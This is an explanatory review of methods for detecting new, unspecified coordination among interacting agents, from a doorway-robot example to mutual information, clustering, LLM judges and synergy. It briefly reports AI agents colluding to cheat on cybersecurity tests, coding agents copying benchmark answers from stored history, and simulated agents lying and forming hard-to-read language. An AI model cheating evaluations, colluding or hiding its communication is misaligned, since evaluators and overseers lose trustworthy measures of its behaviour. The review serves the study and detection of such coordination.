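# Measuring new and effective coordination that nobody specified in multi-agent systems

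## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that share an environment and affect one another through their actions. Examples include robots moving shelves in a warehouse, software players in a computer game, and language models working on the same code. The designers decide what each program can sense, what it can do and what counts as success. They rarely decide every step, and the programs sometimes settle into arrangements that nobody specified, such as a division of labour or a rule about who goes first. Researchers then have to work out from records of what the programs did whether the arrangement is real, new and effective. They have several partial measures for this but no single accepted one.

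The question is partly practical, because an arrangement that nobody designed may work better than the one the designers would have chosen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a trial in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and had them look for security flaws in open-source software. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An engineer who could identify this division of labour in the logs, and show that it helped, could deliberately use it again.

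Claims about emergence, meaning behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts, also need checking. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reported that a start-up called Emergence had watched agents in simulated communities develop a language that human observers found hard to follow. The company had staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns in the same simulation, so the report leaves open how much of the behaviour came from the agents' interactions and how much from the staging.

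Agents can also coordinate in ways that nobody wants. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and call for new methods of detecting how and when such risks arise. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on tests of their cybersecurity skills, and that the outside investigators judged they did not have enough time to read the records by hand. An automatic measure might have detected the coordination earlier.

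### Agents and where their behaviour comes from

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model with tools. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "behaviour" for the entire set of actions of an agent or a system, so even a single action counts. Joint behaviour is the record of what all the agents in a system did over time. A coordination pattern is a recurring regularity in joint behaviour in which what one agent does depends on what the others do, or on what it expects them to do.

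The specification is everything the designers provided, including rules, rewards, prompts, assigned roles, channels, and tools. A pattern is unspecified if the specification neither states it nor leads to it in a way the designers foresaw.

In many robot swarms the specification is a set of rules that an engineer wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning the engineer instead writes a reward, a number that the agent receives after it acts, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for several agents. At each time step every agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the scene, and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The actions together make up the joint action.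 The joint action moves the environment into a new state, each agent receives its reward, and the loop repeats. Agent *i* learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where r(t) is its reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. This matters for the question of what the designers specified, because the formula puts a price on delay. Agents can come under pressure to form an orderly queue although the reward contains no mention of queues.

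Learning is harder when other agents are learning too, because their changing policies make each agent's environment appear to change as it learns. A common response is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has produced strategies in Go, chess, poker and video games that surpass human expertise, though Zhang and colleagues note that it can also settle on poor ones. It also makes coordination harder to measure, because an agent trained only this way may succeed through habits that only its copies share, and researchers cannot detect this from its self-play scores.

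A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes agents built on such models as systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and use other tools, without repeated human input. The prompt, the text that sets an agent its task, is usually short, and the agent also draws on a great deal that it learned in training. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were told to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages, which put them in conflict. In several runs the agents proposed and held a performance contest between the versions, and in one of these the losers gave up their own instructions and let the winner's version stand. Anthropic had not asked for a contest, but the model had learned from human writing, in which people often settle disputes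 that way, so it is unclear how much credit the agents deserve for inventing it.

### A doorway and five tests

In an invented example, two delivery robots, A and B, run short errands on both sides of a doorway wide enough for only one. Their engineers trained them together by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for colliding, and specified nothing else. The robots can see each other near the doorway but cannot exchange messages. After training, the engineers read the log of crossings and find that one robot crosses three times, then the other crosses three times, in a pattern that repeats for hours (AAABBBAAABBB).

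Whether this is new and effective coordination that nobody specified breaks down into five tests.

- Is there a pattern? The runs of three must turn up more regularly than they would if chance decided the order.
- Is it coordination? What A does must depend on B, and the other way round, and not merely on something that drives them both.
- Was it unspecified? The engineers must neither have written the rule nor have foreseen that their rewards and equipment would lead to it.
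- Is it new? The behaviour must differ from those in a stated collection of known behaviours.
- Does it work? It must improve a stated outcome over a stated baseline, for a stated party.

A pattern can pass any one of these and fail another. Suppose each robot's battery lasts three crossings, and the engineers happened to start the robots half a charging cycle apart. The log still shows AAABBB, as regular as before, but the robots are not coordinating, because neither is responding to the other. If the engineers removed B, A would keep to the same timetable.

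Or suppose the batteries are fine and the navigation software tells each robot to give way after three crossings if another robot is waiting. In this case, A would stop pausing if B were removed, so the two do coordinate, but an engineer wrote the rule. If the habit came from training instead, the case for calling it unspecified is much stronger, though still not conclusive. A penalty for collisions makes some kind of turn-taking likely, and the engineers probably expected that, but they had no particular reason to expect the robots to switch after three crossings.

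Even then the habit may not be new. Traffic lights at a one-lane bridge also let cars through in batches from each end. An engineer who counts road traffic among the known behaviours will call the robots' habit a rediscovery, while one who compares it only with what other doorway robots have done may call it new.

Whether crossing in threes works depends on timing, which the order of crossings doesn't show. Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds, and each change from one robot to the other adds 6 seconds while one backs off and the other moves up. Six crossings in threes involve two changes and take 36 seconds, while six crossings in strict alternation involve six changes and take 60. The owner of the building therefore gets more deliveries with threes. But a robot that has finished its turn waits 24 seconds for the next one, compared with 16 under alternation, which is worse for anyone who needs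 an urgent parcel. If changing over took no time, six crossings would take 24 seconds in either order and threes would only lengthen the wait, from 4 seconds to 12, so the habit would be useless even if it were entirely new.

Good results do not require a pattern either. On a quiet night the robots might cross in whatever order they happened to arrive in, with no collisions and hardly any waiting.

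The tests also give different results in real experiments, such as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), a study of language-model agents. It examines whether groups of agents agree on a choice when no information favours either option. According to ScienceAlert, every agent began with one of two arbitrary options, and the researchers then showed one agent at a time the choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers did not prompt them to agree or to follow the majority. Most models still leaned towards the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group had settled on one. The researchers call the strength of this tendency the majority force, and it depends on the model and the size of the group. Groups running Llama 3 70B stopped reaching agreement at around 30 agents, while groups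 running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it at 1,000, the largest number tried.

The agreement is clearly a pattern, and each agent's choice depended on the others' choices. The prompts did not ask for agreement, although an agent that sees only other agents' choices has little else to go on. Following a majority is not a new behaviour by most standards, and the same mathematics has long described how atoms align in a magnet. The experiment cannot show whether the coordination was effective, because neither option was better and agents got no reward for agreeing. Giordano De Marzo, a computational social scientist who worked on the study, told ScienceAlert that it shows a basic ingredient of coordination but not that agents can work together on complex tasks, which seems right.

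### Entropy and mutual information

Many of the measures used for these tests rest on two quantities from information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain an observer is about an outcome before seeing it. One way to build it starts with surprise. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so that halving the probability adds one bit. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

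H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Each face of a fair coin has probability ½ and a surprise of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the entropy of a toss is 1 bit. Stanford University's *Lecture 1* (2017) gives the example of a coin that lands tails 999 times in 1,000. Heads has a surprise of nearly 10 bits but rarely comes up, so the entropy, which is the average surprise, is only about 0.011 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

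Mutual information is a quantity for two things observed together. It is the amount by which seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the other, on average. Learned-Miller (2013), in *Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives the formula:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The fraction compares how often a pair of outcomes occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. For two separate fair coins, heads-heads has probability ¼, which is ½ × ½. The fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same holds for the other three pairs, so the mutual information is 0. If the coins are glued together so that they always match, heads-heads has probability ½ instead of ¼. The fraction is 2 and its logarithm is 1. The same holds for tails-tails, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and seeing one coin is enough to know the other. If the coins match nine times in ten, the mutual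 information is about 0.53 bits. Coins that always land on opposite faces also share 1 bit, because mutual information measures any dependence, not just agreement. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Each robot makes half the crossings in the doorway log, so an observer who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about which robot crosses next. Knowing the recent crossings reduces this uncertainty as follows.

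| Previous crossings known | Uncertainty left about the next one (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Last one | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Last two | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Last three | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who looked only one crossing back would find almost nothing in a log that is in fact perfectly regular.

A high figure also needs careful interpretation, because mutual information measures dependence without distinguishing its causes. The batteries that ran out after three crossings would produce the same table. The choice of variables can also produce a high figure. If we divide the day into slots in which exactly one robot crosses, A's action in a slot gives a full bit of information about B's action in that slot, even if a coin toss decides every crossing, because the doorway fits only one robot at a time. Comparing agents two at a time can miss synergy, which is information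 about an outcome that is available from several agents' actions together but not from any one of them alone.

Short records add another error. The formula requires true probabilities, but an analyst can only estimate them from counts. If two unconnected fair coins are each tossed twice, both will show one head and one tail a quarter of the time. The counts will then give a mutual information of 1 bit, when the true value is zero.

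## What counts as a pattern, and how one is found in the records

The engineers at the doorway could spot their pattern easily because the log held one letter per crossing. Most logs hold far more, and whether a run contains a pattern can depend on how the analyst divides it, for which there is no agreed rule. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) notes that emergent behaviour lacks a consistent definition that yields rigorous tests. Before counting patterns, the analyst has to choose a time window and a level of detail, and decide whether a pattern stays the same when two identical agents swap places.

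The time window is the stretch of the record treated as one item. Suppose the engineers count each robot's crossings in windows of six. Every window of AAABBBAAABBB holds three crossings by each robot, but so does every window of ABABABABABAB, so the counts are the same for runs of three and for strict alternation. Windows of three give AAA and BBB if they start with a run, but AAB and BBA if they start one crossing later, which looks like a different habit. Trying several window lengths and starting points and reporting all the results is safer.

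When the data are recorded within an interval also affects which patterns are found. Birdsey and Szabo (2014), in *An Architecture for Identifying Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated flocks of 20 to 100 birds and drew a graph of which birds had interacted in each short interval. They compared each graph with one from a flock that had already formed. Their program recorded positions only at the end of the interval, so the ordinary comparison missed any flocking that began and ended within it. Before making the comparison, they corrected for this by moving each bird closer to the birds it had interacted with most.

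The level of detail in a description determines which differences are ignored. At a coarse level, the robots "take turns", and AAABBB and ABABAB are the same pattern. They become different patterns once the description includes the order of crossings. If it also includes wheel speeds, no two crossings are identical, so nothing recurs. The same ten runs could therefore support both "the robots learned to take turns in all ten runs" and "the robots learned to cross in threes in one run of ten".

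If the robots are identical, AAABBB and BBBAAA are the same pattern with the names exchanged. With ten agents in ten different roles, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and an analyst who counts each one separately will think a common arrangement is rare. Averaging by name can also hide a pattern. If A makes all the upstairs deliveries in one run and B makes them all in the next, each robot averages half, and the averages don't show the division of labour. Analysts can avoid this by comparing roles instead of names, for example by counting the upstairs deliveries made by the busier robot. But one robot will usually be busier by chance alone. If a coin toss assigns each of ten deliveries, the busier robot makes 6.2 of them on average, so analysts should compare the observed count with 6.2 rather than 5. If one robot is faster or has a different prompt, the names carry information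 and should be kept.

### Watching the recordings

The simplest method is for people to watch some recordings, describe what recurs, and check the description against other recordings. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers by self-play in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. After that, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside the play area received a penalty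 of 10, but no reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Five more strategies followed, each a response to the one before.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | What the team counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million | Ramp movement after preparation |
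| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | About 110 million | Ramps locked during preparation |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million | Box movement after preparation |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still | Boxes locked during preparation |

The descriptions came from watching games, and the counts showed when each strategy became established across three training runs. The counts alone would have been hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage and were surprised by box riding, which they call surfing. The simulator made surfing possible by letting an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was gripping. Surfing appeared in the counts only as a slight rise in box movement, and the team points out that total movement does not show which way an object went. Reward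 was no better a guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

The study's numerical evidence for teamwork is weaker than its evidence for tool use. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers interpret this as a division of labour, but two hiders who ignored each other might also lock more boxes than one. The recordings are more persuasive. In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during preparation, while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to help wall them in. A person watching could recognise this strategy,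 but a program that counted forts around food would have missed it.

But nobody can watch more than a small fraction of several hundred million games. People also notice behaviour that looks purposeful and is easy to name, such as building a fort, and overlook slight tendencies that show only across thousands of games. A person watching the doorway for ten minutes might see robots that seem polite and never notice the threes.

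Baker and colleagues expected watching to become unworkable as environments grew, and proposed transfer tests as a measure of what agents had learned. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, gave them further training on five new tasks, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The tasks were:

- counting boxes that had moved out of view
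- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking boxes in an order the agent had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites
- building a shelter around a cylinder

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on the three middle tasks, but slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting. At building a shelter, which they had in effect practised for millions of games, they reached the same final score as the untrained agents but learned more slowly. The team attributes these results to the agents' skills being too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. The tests also give each task to a single agent, so even a clear success would have shown individual skill and not coordination.

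### Clustering by behaviour descriptors

To find patterns by clustering, the analyst cuts the trajectories (records of what agents did over time) into short clips and summarises each clip as a list of numbers, called a behaviour descriptor. An algorithm groups clips with similar descriptors. People then look at examples from each group and name the group.

DeepMind used this method on agents that had learned to play capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues cut games into two-second clips of 30 steps. They described each step with 56 yes-or-no features from one player's point of view, such as whether it could see its teammate, which room it was in and who held each flag. A neural network learned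 to compress each clip into 128 numbers from which it could rebuild the clip. A standard clustering method then sorted 400,000 compressed clips into 32 groups.

Many of the groups were behaviours that people could recognise, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, and waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic that human players also use. Jaderberg and colleagues could then count how often each behaviour occurred and compare players, which would be hard to do by watching alone. Following a teammate became common midway through training and later mostly disappeared, while base defence was most prominent towards the end. The behaviour profile of human players was closest to that of the agents after 200,000 games, less than halfway through their training.

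The method still depends on choices that people made. The team picked 32 groups, and an algorithm set to find 32 will return 32 even when the data have no natural divisions. A plan that takes a minute never fits in a two-second clip, though it may show up as a sequence of groups. Because the features describe the game from one player's side, "following a teammate" may also cover two players who happen to be heading for the same flag. Clustering also can't recover anything that the 56 features leave out.

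A related method starts from named behaviours and trains a program to recognise them. In *Automatic Recognition of Collective Emergent Behaviors Using Behavioral Metrics*, Yang, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated swarms. They trained five kinds of machine-learning model on seven measures of the whole group, including how tightly it clusters and how well its members' directions line up. They report that the models could recognise diverse collective behaviours, and that each measure contributed something different.

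It is less clear how well such measures work outside the setting they were made for. *How Swarms Differ* (Fialho Jesus and Kuckling, 2026) tested four published sets of measures on six behaviours: two kinds of flocking, two kinds of random walk, gathering together and spreading apart. A classifier using these measures named the right behaviour between 35% and 49% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. The measures from Yang and colleagues scored about 45%. That does not refute the earlier study, because the test used a different classifier, left out one of the seven measures and gave the classifier only half a second of motion at a time, which may be too short for some of these behaviours.

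Fialho Jesus and Kuckling also compared behaviours using one set of measures and a common similarity score, where 1 means identical. Gathering and spreading scored 0.86, while the two kinds of flocking scored 0.83, so the score rated near-opposites as more alike than two versions of the same behaviour. A different way of comparing the same measures clearly separated flocking from gathering. An analyst who clusters behaviour should therefore check that the groups still appear under a different similarity score. A recogniser is also limited to the names on its list, which clustering is not. One trained on fort building and ramp use would have had to label surfing as one of the two.

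### Classifying messages and transcripts

A language model can read far more of the text that language-model agents leave than people can. The analyst writes a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each, and a language model acting as judge assigns categories to every message or step. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared simulated world, used such a codebook to sort the texts its agents left. One category covers attempts to align others' actions towards a shared goal, and another covers lasting shared systems such as templates and workspaces. Each text goes into exactly one category, so a template that also assigns tasks counts as only one of the two.

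The labels need checking against other readers, usually people. The raw share of labels on which two readers agree is misleading when a category is rare, because two readers who almost never use it will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), two judge models gave the same label to 94% of message segments when judging whether an agent was disagreeing, and to 90% when judging whether it was accepting a teammate's contribution. Kappa was lower for disagreement (0.69) than for acceptance (0.81) because the judges would have agreed more often by chance on disagreement. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about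 81% for disagreement and 47% for acceptance.

How well judge models do depends heavily on what they are looking for. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared two judge models with human labels on 40 rounds of negotiation between agents. For rounds in which an agent withdrew from coordinating, kappa was 0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.6. For rounds in which agents recovered from a misunderstanding, it was 0.12 and 0.30. The judges found such recoveries in 47.5% and 40% of rounds, about three times as often as the human, who found them in 15%. The sample is small, and the human saw agents specialising in only four rounds, so the kappa of 0.53 for that label could easily change with a few more examples.

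Coarser categories are easier to agree on. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a model and a human labelled 85 sentences by function, such as asserting something or making a commitment. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.53 with 51 categories and 0.88 when the researchers merged them into five. The sentences came from ordinary conversations, not agent logs, but the trade-off is the same. A codebook with one broad category for "coordination" will give reliable labels, but a queue and an auction will get the same label.

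Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts who looked for invented facts in multi-agent transcripts agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.40, while an automated judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.71. Human readers are most useful for finding mistakes that judge models share. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had two models from different companies label 13,786 messages from group chats between agents, and kept only the labels on which both agreed. One label marked responses to another agent's failure, such as taking over its work. A human who read 609 of the messages found that the models had wrongly given this label to messages that merely addressed everyone in the group by name. El Kandoussi removed these with a simple rule, after which the human and one of the models agreed at a mean kappa of 0.73.

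A classifier also can label only the text it receives. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents each had a short arithmetic task and what looked like a private scratchpad, but the scratchpad was shared. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation. No prompt mentioned other agents, yet some models solved the joint problem, using only the shared store. Their success depended on whether they wrote down their intermediate result and checked the store again. The agents exchanged no messages that could be classified, so an analyst would have needed a log of who wrote what in the store and when others read it.

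A codebook covers only the patterns its writer thought of, and several tools from 2026 try to find others. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), some language-model agents read a sample of transcripts and propose patterns, while others test each proposal against every transcript and report how common it is. Separating these steps helps because a pattern that stands out in 20 transcripts may have appeared there by chance.

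Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, leave the judgement to human reviewers and use software to select what they read first. The tool summarises each action in general terms, places similar summaries near each other on a map, and highlights regions where one group of transcripts has many more actions than the others. The groups might be different models on the same task, or the same model on different tasks. On a coding benchmark called Commit0, the map led the researchers to agents that were copying answers from the project's stored history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. In three test cases, a reviewer reached the first confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading at random. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge, rated a similar action from another benchmark as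 routine until the researchers told it about the problem.

Hodoscope needs a comparison group, so a habit that every group shares will not stand out. It also analyses single actions, which is a serious drawback for studying coordination. At the doorway, each crossing looks like every other, and the pattern lies only in their order. To find it, an analyst would have to examine stretches of joint behaviour instead of single actions. Much of the large-scale work on transcripts avoids this problem by leaving out groups of agents. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, started with 345,667 recordings of agents at work and discarded the multi-agent runs because these do not form a single sequence of steps.

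### Planting a known pattern

With all these methods, nobody knows which patterns were missed. Manglik and colleagues measured how much each of several tools had found, but they had to build the list of correct answers from the tools' pooled findings, and they caution that this is not an independent measure. The list would leave out any pattern that every tool missed.

A planted-pattern check tests a method against a known answer. One person inserts a known coordination pattern into some logs that otherwise lack it, and another runs the method without knowing which logs contain it. The method's hit rate is the share of planted patterns it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of untouched logs it flags. *Identification of Emergent Collaborative Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Howell, 2021) used an early form of this check. Howell tried a method for describing team strategies on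 teams controlled by simple scripts, whose strategies were already known, before applying it to trained agents in a chasing game.

In a perfect AAABBB log from the doorway, each crossing is made by a different robot from the one three crossings earlier. Suppose a detector makes this comparison for 20 crossings in a row and flags the stretch if the robots differ at least 15 times. To check the detector, the engineers plant stretches in which the robots follow the rule only part of the time. The detector flags the following shares of them.

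| How often the robots keep to the rule | Stretches flagged |
|---|---|
| Always | 100% |
| 90% of the time | 99% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 50% (coin tosses, no pattern) | 2% |

So this detector is good at finding firm habits and poor at finding loose ones, and finding nothing is no evidence against a loose one. With a 2% false alarm rate, if a log has 100 separate stretches and one contains the habit at 80% strength, the engineers should expect two false alarms and a little less than one correct find.

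Planting decoys, such as strict alternation (ABABAB), is also useful. In that sequence, too, the robot that crosses is never the one from three places earlier, so the detector flags it every time. Without decoys, the engineers would believe the detector found threes when it actually found regular turn-taking.

Planting a pattern is harder in transcripts. If a researcher writes a fake exchange in which two agents agree on a division of labour, a judge model may recognise it by its style, which would inflate the hit rate. It is better to instruct the agents being studied to coordinate in some runs and then remove the instruction from the log.

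The check also covers only patterns that somebody thought to plant, so it could not have included box surfing, which nobody at OpenAI expected. Testing a method on past surprises can partly make up for this. Zhong and colleagues ran Hodoscope blind on transcripts from a model whose test had accidentally exposed the answers. Others had already found this flaw, and the team recovered it from a cluster that made up only 2% of the model's actions.

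## Telling coordination apart from coincidence and shared causes

Once the engineers have found a regular pattern, they still have to find out whether the robots are responding to each other. Suppose they look at every moment when both robots want to use the doorway, and note which of them goes. The shares are:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A waits | 0.45 | 0.05 |

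Each robot goes half the time, so if the two acted independently, every cell would hold 0.25. The mutual information is

0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

With a few hundred such moments in the log, chance almost never produces a figure this high, so the engineers can rule out coincidence, but not yet a shared cause. A traffic light over the doorway could produce the same table and the same 0.53 bits without either robot looking at the other. Suppose the light gives each robot the right of way half the time, and each robot obeys it but independently misreads it 5.3% of the time. In 90% of cases both robots read it correctly or both misread it, and exactly one of them goes. In the other 10% they both go or both wait, equally often.

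The remedy is to condition on the light by calculating the mutual information separately for each setting and averaging the results. When the light favours A, A goes 94.7% of the time and B waits 94.7% of the time. Both happen 89.7% of the time, which is 0.947 × 0.947, as expected if the robots choose independently. The same holds for the other combinations, so the conditional mutual information is zero. If the robots had been watching each other and ignoring the light, conditioning on it would have left the full 0.53 bits.

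Conditioning works only for causes that the log records. It can also mislead if the analyst conditions on a result of the actions. Suppose robots A and B each decide whether to go by tossing their own coin, and a sensor records whether exactly one of them went. Over the whole log, the mutual information between their actions is zero. But if the analyst keeps only the moments when exactly one robot went, A's action determines B's, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

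Agents can also use a shared signal to coordinate. Two robots might learn to take turns using a flickering corridor lamp that nobody intended as a signal, with each following the lamp only because the other does. Conditioning on the lamp would remove all the statistical dependence between their actions, even though each robot acts on what it expects the other to do. To detect this coordination, the engineers would have to make one robot ignore the lamp, train the other further, and see whether it also stops following the lamp.

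### Synergy

The sensor in the coin-tossing example computes an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) uses this function to illustrate synergy. Neither A's action nor B's carries any information about the sensor's reading on its own, but together they determine it completely, so the entire 1 bit of information they carry about it is synergy.

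Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition to separate synergy from other kinds of information. It divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y into information that only X₁ provides, information that only X₂ provides, redundant information that either provides alone, and synergistic information that only the combination provides:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

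I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₂

The ordinary formula gives the three left-hand sides, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so an analyst needs one more constraint, usually a definition of redundancy. One common definition, MMI, takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Williams and Beer's definition, I_min, takes the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each outcome of the target, then averages over the outcomes.

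The choice of definition matters a good deal, as an example adapted from Williams and Beer shows. Suppose A, B or nobody is in the doorway, each a third of the time. One detector shows whether A is there, and another shows whether B is. Each detector alone provides 0.918 bits about who is in the doorway, and together they provide 1.585 bits. The two definitions divide this total as follows.

| | I_min | MMI |
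|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| Unique to each detector | 0.333 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The same detectors have twice as much synergy under MMI. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on the best one. No definition can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are incompatible.

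Liardi and colleagues also describe a flaw in I_min and MMI, which compare how much two sources reveal but not whether they reveal the same thing. Suppose two robots have never met, and each simply repeats its own last action. Each robot's present action gives 1 bit about the pair's next actions, and together they give 2 bits. Because the two amounts are equal, both definitions count 1 bit as redundant. The unique parts are then zero and the remaining 1 bit is counted as synergy, even though neither robot influences the other.

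Even with a perfect definition, synergy and coordination would differ. The coin-tossing robots have one bit of synergy about the sensor because of how the sensor works, but they don't coordinate. The robots that cross in threes do coordinate. When A goes, B waits, so you can learn as much from either robot's action as from both together. Their information is therefore all redundant, and they have no synergy about any target.

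This matters because some researchers treat synergy as the test of emergence. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They say that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Their proposal makes claims of emergence easier to check, but it would exclude the doorway habit, which is plainly coordination. They also acknowledge that analysts have to justify their choice of parts, target, timescale and definition of redundancy, because the theory does not determine them.

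### Comparing the record with shuffled versions

A raw synergy score means little without a baseline. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured the synergy between the premises of arguments and the claims they supported. Synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token (a word or part of a word) in real pairings and 0.51 in randomly shuffled ones. Much of the information in the real pairings was redundant or unique, while the shuffled pairings contained little information, and that little appeared as synergy.

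Analysts usually compare the real score with scores from a null model, an artificial version of the data with the coordination removed. They shuffle the record many times, score each shuffled version, and calculate the p-value, which is the proportion of shuffled scores that match or exceed the real one. A small p-value means a score as high as the real one would be surprising if the null model were true.

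If the engineers shuffle B's actions completely, they destroy its habits as well as its connection with A, so the comparison can't separate the two. It is better to slide B's whole record forwards or backwards in time, which keeps its habits and breaks only the alignment with A. But this fails for the perfect threes. That pattern repeats every six crossings, so there are only six distinct shifts. Two of them give 1 bit of mutual information and the other four give 0.08. A third of the shifts therefore score as high as the real log, so the test can't reach a low p-value however long the log is. The test also couldn't rule out the batteries as the cause.

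### A guessing game without communication

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to language-model agents. In its experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

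The game is hard for agents that behave identically. If the target is 253 and all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high, and the group can swing between the two indefinitely. Some agents have to guess differently from others for the group to succeed. In preliminary tests with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

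Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that remains possible.
- The persona prompt added a short description of a character, such as a systematic quantum computing engineer who enjoys classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the persona and told the agent to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

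For each agent, Riedl recorded how far its guess was from an equal share of the target, and reduced this to two categories, low and high. The group's error, V, was the total minus the target. One measure, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, is the synergy between two agents' present guesses about their joint next guesses, using I_min. Riedl calculated it for all 45 pairs in a group and took the median. Another, the practical criterion, compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the agents' guesses predict it one at a time:

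S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent k's guess now; V next)

A positive score means the total is more informative than its parts appear to be separately. Redundancy lowers the score because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. A group with synergy could therefore still score below zero.

Riedl also looked at groups of three agents. I₃ is the information that the three agents' guesses jointly carry about the next group error. G₃ is I₃ minus the information carried by the most informative pair among the three, so it shows whether the third agent adds any information.

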